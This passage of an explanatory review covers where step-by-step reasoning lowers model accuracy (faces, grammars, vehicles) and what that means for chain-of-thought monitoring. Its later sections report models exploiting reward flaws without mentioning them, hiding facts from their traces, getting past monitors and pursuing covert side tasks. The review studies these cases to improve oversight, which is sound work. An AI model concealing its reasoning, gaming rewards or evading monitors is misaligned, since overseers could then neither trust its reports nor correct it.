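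In their conference poster, Liu and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the look of a whole face and a list of its features, an explanation psychologists had proposed for people. In a published trace that fits this explanation, GPT-4o chose the wrong face because the ear shape and hairstyle seemed to match.

A second version of the task counts against the explanation that step-by-step reasoning does harm because faces are hard to describe, though this version had only 100 problems. The five faces had different descriptions, so words should have been much more useful. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 32 per cent when it reasoned step by step, a bigger drop than in the original version. Liu and colleagues think this suggests that the harm extends to face recognition in general.

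The task also differs from the human experiment because the first face stays in the model's input. People had to remember the robber's face, and describing it could interfere with their fading memory. A model can refer back to the picture, so any harm must come from how it compares the pictures.

One possibility is that models are bad at converting images into text. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to draw fictional people from their names. The models drew the right eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories, but did little better than guessing when asked to describe the same features in words. People can easily name hair colour, so this is a fault in the models, not a limit of language. However, the experiment tested the models' memory of faces from training, not their ability to describe a face in the prompt.

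Models that describe an image in words may then rely too much on their description. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave six vision-language models text that contradicted the images, and many of the answers copied the text. If models treat their own descriptions the same way, one wrong detail in the reasoning trace could override what the image shows.

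### Vehicles that break the pattern

The third task copies the vehicle experiment of Williams and colleagues. It keeps two exceptions to the climate pattern among ten vehicles but replaces each vehicle's colour with a unique licence plate. The model guessed each vehicle's category, was told the right answer, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. The earlier vehicles and answers stayed in its input, so from the second pass on it could find each vehicle's answer by looking up its plate.

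GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rose from 2.3 to 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus's from 2.4 to 5.5. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it often never learned the whole list, and its accuracy levelled off at about 80 per cent, the share of vehicles that follow the climate rule. Reasoning did help on the first pass, when there was no earlier answer to look up.

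The harm disappeared when the prompt explained how to solve the task. When told to focus on the licence plate, GPT-4o learned the list in only 11 of 30 runs. Telling it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate raised this to 14 of 15. With both instructions, it learned every list on the second pass, with or without steps. So writing steps doesn't stop a model from using the plates, but without these instructions GPT-4o reasoned about the wrong feature. A user who doesn't know which feature matters couldn't write them.

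Liu and colleagues attribute the models' failure to the same preference for broad, simple rules that seems to explain the human result, but one of their follow-up tests does not fit this explanation well. They replaced the plate with a "license plate type" that was always 0 for one category and 1 for the other, which makes the rule as broad and simple as possible, with no exceptions. GPT-4o found this rule in an average of 1.84 passes when it answered directly, but when it reasoned step by step, it failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 runs.

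A better explanation may be that reasoning draws the model to features it can elaborate on. A vehicle that "drives in jungles" suggests rough ground and a need for manoeuvrability, while a 0 or a 1 suggests nothing. In a published trace, GPT-4o wrote about both the ground and manoeuvrability, and proposed that Class A meant commercial vehicles. The same tendency would explain why longer reasoning made the grade predictions in Gema and colleagues' experiments rely more on sleep and stress.

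### Logic, tilting cups and apartments

Liu and colleagues found no consistent harm on the other three tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, combined across the three sets of logic problems and across the three difficulty levels of the apartment task. A dash means they didn't test the model on that task.

| Model | Logic, direct | Logic, steps | Cups, direct | Cups, steps | Apartments, direct | Apartments, steps |
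|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52 | 93 | 38 | 40 | 61 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66 | 68 | 42 | 38 | 64 | 76 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64 | 58 | 42 | 38 | 55 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71 | 66 | 35 | 36 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 81 | – | – | 43 | 10 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | – | – | 39 | 31 | – | – |

The logic task had 3,216 questions about whether two statements could both be true. The first had the form "if A, then it is always the case that B". The second was either "A, but not B", which contradicts the first, or just "not B", which is consistent with it. One prompt asked for ordinary reasoning, and another, as in the human experiment, asked for an explanation of how the second statement could be true. Models did about equally well with both prompts, and the table averages the two.

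Liu and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped here because the models were trained on a great deal of formal logic, while the human participants had no training in it. This explains the large gains of GPT-4o and Llama, which scored near chance when they answered directly, but not why Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse, since they were presumably trained on just as much logic. Liu and colleagues describe those two as the best at answering directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus on all three sets of problems and still gained slightly from reasoning in steps.

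In the cup task, each model was shown a glass of water and an empty glass, and had to choose how far to fill the empty one so that both would spill at the same tilt. No model's accuracy differed significantly with and without step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning in words doesn't hurt the models' performance because, unlike people, they have no experience of movement. That is plausible, but the test would probably have missed a moderate loss in accuracy, because it had only 100 problems with four options each and no model got more than 42 per cent right.

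Each problem in the apartment task described four apartments with 80 statements apiece. Two of the four models chose clearly better when reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o improved slightly. Llama's score fell to 10 per cent because it failed to return an answer after its reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to memory. People saw each statement for four seconds, but a model has all 320 in its input and can add up their importance.

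People and models may not differ here, because the human result failed to replicate. For the other tasks, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to the experiments might have removed the harm.

### Comparison with 378 earlier results

Finding harm on three of six tasks could be luck, so Liu and colleagues tested whether choosing tasks from psychology finds failures more often than choosing them at random. They compared their 50 comparisons of direct answering and step-by-step reasoning with 100,000 random samples. Each sample contained 50 of the 378 comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had run on 14 models. No sample had a larger average drop in performance from reasoning, and only 11 had at least as many drops.

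The test supports the modest conclusion that step-by-step reasoning does worse on these tasks than on a typical mixture of benchmarks. But that mixture contains a lot of mathematics and symbolic problems, where such reasoning helps most, so a baseline without the mathematics would be fairer. In the 47 comparisons outside the vehicle task, step-by-step reasoning lowered the published scores by only about 0.3 points on average. That isn't very different from the 0.7-point gain that Sprague and colleagues found outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks.

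The 50 comparisons are also far from independent, because they come from only six tasks. Three of the five largest losses outside the vehicle task come from Llama's missing answers about apartments, and a fourth comes from comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o. The individual tasks, particularly GPT-4o's results on grammars and vehicles, therefore give stronger evidence of harm than the combined test.

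These experiments also do not measure the effect of distribution shift. The random grammars and generated faces were new to the models, but unlike the cipher experiments, these had no familiar version of equal difficulty for comparison. They therefore show that step-by-step reasoning can hurt performance on new material, but not whether the novelty causes the harm. The tasks mostly test perception or learning from examples.

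### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of all six tasks on newer models. The closest studies only partly support the pattern.

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model set to low effort, in three experiments with artificial languages. In one, the models judged strings from two grammars and were told after each string whether they were right. Both improved with practice. GPT-4o was more accurate overall, with moderate evidence for the difference (a Bayes factor of 4.63, meaning the data were 4.63 times as likely if the models differed as if they didn't).

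In another experiment, the models read 24 correct sentences of an invented language and then judged new ones. O3-mini rejected nearly all of them, including the correct ones, and in some runs it explained that a sentence had to match one of the examples exactly. GPT-4o accepted about 60 per cent of the correct sentences. O3-mini's rule was far too strict, like the seven-letter rule that GPT-4o wrote in Liu and colleagues' task.

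In the remaining experiment, unlike the others, o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. The models saw invented nouns, some with the regular plural ending "-ka" and others with irregular endings, and had to form new plurals. When five of the nine nouns were regular, human adults used "-ka" 65 per cent of the time, o3-mini 76 per cent and GPT-4o 42 per cent. When only three were regular, the figures were 52, 57 and 5 per cent. O3-mini was also better at identifying the regular ending afterwards. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so none of these results isolates its effect, but they do not show that reasoning models are generally weak at picking up patterns.

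In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested a prediction that follows from Liu and colleagues' results. People and models absorb which words tend to occur together, so they may learn stereotypes in the same way as artificial grammars. If reasoning disrupts the use of such patterns, it should also weaken stereotyped associations. The models assigned words, such as those for careers and families, to names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 1 means completely stereotyped choices, and 0 means no bias.

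| Direct answers | With reasoning | Score, direct | Score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Same model | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Same model, prompted | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the most informative because the weights stayed the same and the change was large. But Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that carry no social stereotype. "Cause", for example, is neutral in meaning but usually appears with bad things such as damage, and "restore" with good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned patterns in general. More likely, reasoning lets some models detect a stereotype and apply their fairness training.

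Newer tests of vision models have mixed results too. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) had six models read measuring instruments with thinking off and on. Thinking helped very little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), by contrast, thinking improved every model at every level of a visual reasoning test, and the open models scored close to chance without it.

The difference probably lies in how much the model has to work out once it has seen the picture correctly. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) supports this to some extent, because it compares many tasks on the same 12 open models. Thinking raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it raised accuracy by 13.9 points on counting colours, which is easy to do in written steps, and lowered it by 8.9 on judging volume. All six of Liu and colleagues' vision models lost accuracy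 on faces, so the harm on some visual tasks has persisted in models released since 2024, but reasoning does not always hurt perception.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) similarly distinguishes computation from pattern recognition. Thinking models beat instruction-tuned ones on four of six benchmarks because they made fewer errors or recovered from them more often. They did worse on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching. That label is debatable, because LogiQA2 consists of logic questions and one could easily call any task "pattern matching" after reasoning has failed on it.

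Current reasoning models may have overcome much of the difficulty with grammars, as they have with the grid rules of ARC-AGI-2, so o1-preview's 57.7 per cent is a poor estimate of how they would score.

### How far the human parallel extends

Liu and colleagues use the parallel between people and models to find tasks worth testing, without claiming that models think as people do. For that purpose, the parallel only has to be right fairly often. Explaining the failures is harder, because the same loss of accuracy can have different causes in people and in models.

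It is hard to decide which human condition corresponds to chain of thought. Thinking aloud barely affects people's accuracy, whereas explaining can lower it. "Let's think step by step" sounds more like a request to think aloud, in which case the human evidence predicts little harm. But a model that writes steps performs computation it otherwise wouldn't, which makes the steps more like an explanation. People also explained each vehicle's category after learning it, while the models reasoned before they guessed.

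Models resemble people more in which problems take them longer than in how the extra time relates to success. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that models write longer traces on the problems that take people longer. On any given problem, though, people's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, while the reverse was true for models. People tended to give up on the attempts they failed, while models kept going, hedging more on one set of puzzles and repeating themselves more on another.

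*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that confuse people, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. But it also often wrote about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, on the ordinary sentences used for comparison, which people understand at once, so the resemblance to human difficulty is limited.

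## What this means for monitoring reasoning traces

Developers increasingly run models as agents that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, often with a second model monitoring them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and alerts people or blocks an action when something looks wrong. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. A trace is especially useful evidence because the model writes it before acting, so a monitor may spot a bad plan in time to stop it.

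### Correct steps, causes and predictions

People who read a trace tend to assume three things about it. Suppose a model given the pen problem writes "4 packs of 12 make 48 pens, and 48 minus 9 is 39" and answers 39.

- The steps are correct if the arithmetic is right and fits the question. A reader can check this without knowing anything about the model.
- The steps caused the answer if different steps would have led to a different answer. If someone changes the 48 to 58 and the model then answers 49, it was using the written number. If it still answers 39, it either noticed the mistake or got the answer some other way. Faithfulness is about this kind of dependence.
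- The steps let an observer predict behaviour if reading them makes it easier to tell what the model will do, for example whether it will subtract whenever a problem contains the word "left".

A trace can have any of these properties without the others. GPT-4 sometimes decoded every letter of a cipher correctly and then gave a different word. Steps full of mistakes can still cause the answer, and when they do, they are very useful to a monitor. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave sensible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, though the position of the stockings had influenced their choice.

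A monitor mainly needs the trace to predict the answer, and the trace can do that without causing it. A falling barometer predicts rain in the same way, because low pressure affects both. But if some unwritten process produces both the trace and the answer, the two may agree on familiar problems and disagree on unfamiliar ones. A monitor developed only on cases where they agree would give no warning of the disagreement.

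### When a model has to write its steps

The main reason to expect traces to be informative is that models can't do some tasks without them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains this in terms of serial reasoning, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. If a task needs more successive operations than the network can carry out before it writes a token, the reasoning has to pass through the text.

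Suppose a plan takes 100 operations in sequence and the model can do at most 20 in a row internally. It then has to work in at least five stages and write down at least four intermediate results to connect them. A monitor that can read those results sees part of the plan. If the model could do all 100 operations internally, it wouldn't have to write anything, and whatever it did write might play no role in the computation.

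The necessity argument sets only a minimum on what the model must write. The monitor has to understand the four results, and the model can still do everything between them without writing it down. More importantly, a model may need twenty lines to solve a problem but none to be swayed by a hint, a stereotype or a popularity label, because heuristics by definition take little computation. The argument therefore gives the least protection against shortcuts, which tend to fail under distribution shift.

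Written steps may also account for less of a model's computation than they appear to. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model solved 77.1 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems without written steps. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, accuracy rose by 12.4 points. Those numbers contain no information about the problem, but each extra token gives the network another place to compute in parallel. GPT-4 had gained almost nothing from writing asterisks in place of decoded letters. So when written steps improve a newer model's accuracy, that doesn't prove the model used their content. To test that, researchers have to change the content and check whether the answers change.

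Another way to test the argument is to give a model more unwritten computation and see whether its traces become less informative. Looped models allow this because they pass each token through the same layers several times. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gave models questions whose answers depended on one fact and told them to conceal it. A monitor judged whether the trace stated the fact and used it. Increasing the loops in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four to eight lowered the share of traces that did both from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent in logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 in science and from 54.4 to 43.6 in engineering. Question difficulty and trace length did not fully explain the drop.

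On other subjects the trend was weaker or different, and looped models were not substantially less monitorable than ordinary models of the same size or depth. So extra hidden computation can reduce what a model writes down, as the argument predicts, but the effect depends on the task.

### Whether unfamiliar tasks need written steps

If unfamiliar tasks were the ones that required written reasoning steps, monitoring would work best where people most want it. The experiments on small models give some support to this hope. Yao and colleagues' model could combine two facts it had only seen separately if it wrote down the entity that linked them, but it never learned to combine them when it answered directly.

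Large models can now do much more of this internally. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks on which the model had to answer at once, including these:

| Task | Correct without written steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten look-ups | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1, grid puzzles | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, harder grid puzzles | 55 |
| Sudoku | 31 |
| Crosswords | 24 |
| KenKen, number grids with arithmetic clues | 15 |

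The order more likely reflects the many deductions that depend on each other in sudoku and KenKen than the novelty of the puzzles. If novelty decided whether a model needs written steps, Astra should have done better on sudoku, one of the most familiar puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are meant to be new. The comparison isn't clean, because ARC-AGI-2 had been out for about 18 months by then and its style of puzzle was no longer as new.

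Whether a task needs step-by-step reasoning seems to depend on how many operations have to happen in sequence, not on how far the task is from the training data. A problem that is new because it combines many known operations needs the steps, but one that is new only because a cue has stopped being predictive may not. A model that still relies on the cue can reach its wrong answer immediately, then write steps that lead there. A monitor can therefore put some trust in the trace of a long, unfamiliar calculation, but much less in the trace of an unfamiliar judgement that a single cue could settle.

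### Planted hints

Researchers can test whether traces reveal the real causes of answers only in cases where they know the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) created such cases by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its trace mentioned the hint's influence. Claude's traces did so in 25 per cent of cases on average and R1's in 39 per cent.

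Acknowledgements were rarer on harder questions. The rate was 44 per cent lower for Claude and 32 per cent lower for R1, in relative terms, on graduate-level science questions than on the more general questions of MMLU. Chen and colleagues also trained models in environments with a flaw that let them earn rewards without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their traces.

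The results for harder questions are consistent with the necessity argument. Harder questions should require more writing, but adopting a professor's answer takes no calculation, however hard the question is, so the argument doesn't imply that the trace would mention it. The hint experiments show that the absence of a cue from a trace is very weak evidence that the cue had no influence, but they can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would miss misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning.

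### Confidence that comes too early

A model that has taken a shortcut doesn't need its own steps, so it should be sure of its answer before it has worked through them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this to detect shortcuts without relying on what the trace says. Their method, ConfLens, stops the trace after each step and looks at the probabilities the model would give to possible answers at that point. It measures how spread out they are by their entropy:

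H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Four equally likely answers give an entropy of 2 bits. If one answer has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Low entropy from the first steps on suggests that the model has already settled on an answer.

The researchers got models to take shortcuts in three ways. Some prompts presented the right answer as a professor's opinion. Others included the answer without comment, for instance as the question's number, and the models had learned to use it during reinforcement learning. In the third, the training program had a flaw, such as accepting any answer divisible by 5. A trace counted as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or flaw in place and failed without it.

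The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of shortcuts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The text monitor is GPT-4o reading the trace. TRACE is an earlier method that also uses partial traces but takes at least ten times as long as ConfLens.

| Task | Source of the shortcut | Text monitor | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
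| Mathematics | Announced answer | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics | Answer slipped into the prompt | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics | Flawed marking | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code | Announced answer | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code | Answer slipped into the prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code | Flawed marking | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens did far better than the text monitor when the shortcut came from training, but hardly better on code with an announced answer. Asking the model how confident it was did not work reliably, and in some settings its stated confidence was a less accurate guide than chance.

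A model may also be confident early because it knows the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept only challenging mathematics questions, where this should be rare. The same threshold would presumably raise many false alarms on easy, familiar questions, so anyone using the method on a new mix of tasks would have to choose a new one. Some of their labels may also be wrong. If a model ignored the hint but got a question right half the time, and it answered once with the hint and once without, it would look like it had taken a shortcut in a quarter of cases. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't share with outsiders.

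### Swapped steps, written and hidden

Altering the steps tests more directly whether they affect the answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, replaced a model's steps on one MMLU question with its steps from another, then let it answer as if the new steps were its own. They compared ordinary written steps with those of COCONUT, a method in which the model uses its internal state as the next input instead of turning it into a word. COCONUT's steps are not text, so a monitor has nothing to read until the answer. The table gives percentages.

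| Model | Written steps: own | Written steps: swapped | Answers changed | Hidden steps: own | Hidden steps: swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 23.1 |

Swapping written steps greatly reduced performance on MMLU, even though models mostly do about as well on that benchmark without steps, except on questions that involve equations. So a trace can determine the answer even when the model could have managed without it.

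The damage may have occurred, though, because LLaMA 2 and Falcon just copied the option letter that the borrowed steps led to and used little else in the trace. With four options, a model that did this would be right about 25 per cent of the time and change its answer about 75 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what happened with both.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that swapping hidden steps barely affected accuracy, and they conclude that these steps are placeholders and the model answers directly. They also report that COCONUT consistently relied on shortcuts in tests where they made certain options more likely to be correct or put a passage related to the answer before the question. Shortcuts in hidden states are hard to monitor because there is no text in which to look for them.

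But the swapping test used only five hidden steps, in small models, on questions that mostly don't need steps of any kind, so the hidden steps had little to contribute. They might matter a great deal on a task that requires long serial computation. They would then be more worrying, because the model would use them for computation that it otherwise has to write out.

### Detectors on unfamiliar ground

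Detectors of unfaithful reasoning are developed on particular models and tasks, so they may also fail to generalize. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they still work under a distribution shift. It ran six types of detector on 14,996 traces from eight model families, covering mathematics, common sense and other reasoning. It also altered traces in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing or translating them, and checked whether the detectors' verdicts stayed the same.

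Detector accuracy is measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 when applied to new subjects, models or languages. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages, no better than guessing. Detectors trained on open models and tested on commercial ones scored between 0.52 and 0.60. Training on three or four models instead of one raised the average on unseen models to 0.65, which is still poor.

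Mohammad and colleagues had predicted that the shifts would also explain most of the changed verdicts, but they found that more than 80 per cent of the disagreement between verdicts came from random variation between runs. Their detector, SIFT, gave 64 per cent fewer inconsistent verdicts than the best single run of a rival, but averaging a rival over four runs almost closed the gap. SIFT also gave no verdict on 51 per cent of traces.

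They conclude that random variation is the real barrier and that the field's focus on distribution shift may be misdirected. This goes too far, because a detector can give the same wrong verdict every time. Averaging over several runs takes little compute and would make verdicts more consistent, but there is no reason to expect it to fix a detector whose ranking is no better than chance in a new language.

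Their theory includes a more basic limit. If two models' answers respond identically to every change in their reasoning steps, a detector that uses only those responses cannot tell the models apart, even if the steps cause the answers in only one of them. Examining the network's internals may help, but detectors that do so must also work on new models.

### One model's trace in another model

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether a trace leads other models to the same answer as the model that wrote it. This matters for prediction because a monitor is usually another model. They used 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a clinical value. Before giving a trace to other models, they had a model remove any statement of the final answer.

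Five models agreed with each other 25 per cent of the time without a reasoning trace and 66 per cent of the time when they shared one. On tasks that require inferring an instruction from a few examples, agreement rose only from 54 to 62 per cent. Written calculations evidently transfer between models better than guesses about a rule.

Some of the added agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45 per cent of the medical problems correctly without a trace and 24 per cent when given a trace from a much weaker model. After reinforcement learning, traces from a small DeepSeek model raised agreement among the other models from 11 to 39 per cent, while their accuracy stayed at about 30 per cent. In a survey, 15 researchers also preferred the kinds of trace that produced more agreement, and agreement predicted their ratings better than accuracy did.

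When an agent's reasoning trace leads a monitor to the agent's wrong answer, the monitor has succeeded if it only has to predict what the agent will do, but failed if it has to judge whether the answer is right. A developer who wants the monitor to do both could have it solve the problem before it reads the trace. This would take more computation and would not help with problems that are too hard for the monitor.

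### More reasoning without writing

The necessity argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes. For GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is wide because the model got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks. To get a usable estimate, the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assume the model would fail them all. These figures are for 50 per cent success; for 80 per cent, the same calculation gives about a minute and a half.

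UK AISI found a similar jump with mathematics alone. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra, without writing out steps, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and that no earlier model tested had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Ordinary progress in pretraining seems to be driving this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity and to some changes in architecture. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of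 a strong correlation with perplexity. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers can unintentionally weaken the necessity argument by building better models.

What a model can do without writing out its reasoning matters more if it can also choose what to leave out of its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces, and that more training after pretraining made them worse at it. But the November study reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase this control. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI's tests found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content on request, but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests explicitly requested the omissions, they don't show how often models leave content out unprompted.

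In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In one simulated test, where the monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, also describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

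### Relying on traces

The best argument for using traces is that monitors catch more with them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had GPT-5 try to complete a side task unnoticed. Access to its traces raised the share of attempts that monitors caught by over 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Claude's traces, which may have left out revealing details, but monitors also caught Claude very often without the summaries, which left less room for improvement.

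A trace doesn't have to be complete to be useful in this way. A monitor can catch an agent that mentions its side task once in a long trace, even if the rest of the trace doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasoning. The hint experiments, by contrast, count a trace as a failure whenever it omits one particular influence. The low rates that Chen and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the large benefit that METR found.

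Developers can also do something to keep traces informative. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one. A developer could therefore pay for monitorability with extra computation. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more direct approach, an additional stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

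I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace C. The training involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one. The training restored monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with ordinary traces. However, mutual information only measures how well the trace predicts the output, so a trace could score well by including an answer that the model reached some other way. Bakker and Anwar report that the traces also became more relevant to the final answer.

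Relying on reasoning traces is hard to justify, partly because the properties that make them useful are eroding and partly because their failures are hard to see. A trace can look tidy and plausible even when the model took a shortcut, which leaves a monitor with no sign of the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, described trace monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended using it alongside other safety methods. But in September 2026 Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted by The Stack, wrote that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now". The lack of a substitute is a good reason to keep monitoring traces, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

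A monitor that works on familiar tasks needs another test before anyone relies on it for different ones. The losses in *SIFT* suggest retesting it for each new language, subject and version of the agent, and running it several times on the same traces. Some test cases need a known cause, which planted hints can supply. Others should require the agent to plan at length, because hints alone would make traces look worse than they are.

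The false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks needs checking too. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of harmless traces raises 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 of them. If traces on unfamiliar tasks look odd and the rate rises to 5 per cent, there are 5,000 false alarms, and reviewers may respond by making the monitor less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real problems.

Developers also have to choose between accuracy and a trace they can monitor on tasks where explicit reasoning lowers accuracy. GPT-4o judged artificial grammars far better when it answered directly, so a user who cared only about accuracy would turn the reasoning off. Losing the trace on such tasks can matter less than it seems. In Zheng and colleagues' puzzles, many right answers followed a wrong statement of the rule, so the trace was a poor guide to how the model had found them. But a monitor might still have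 found something else in the trace, such as an intention to ignore an instruction.

Asking for an explanation after a direct answer doesn't replace a reasoning trace, because the explanation comes too late to have caused the answer. Running the model with and without reasoning and reviewing cases where the answers differ would catch some errors, but the trace would come from a different run than the answer. For a model that only sorts photographs, accuracy can reasonably come first. For an agent that can spend money or delete files, a somewhat less accurate model with a trace may be the better choice, provided tests on the agent's actual tasks show that the monitor catches more with the trace than without it.
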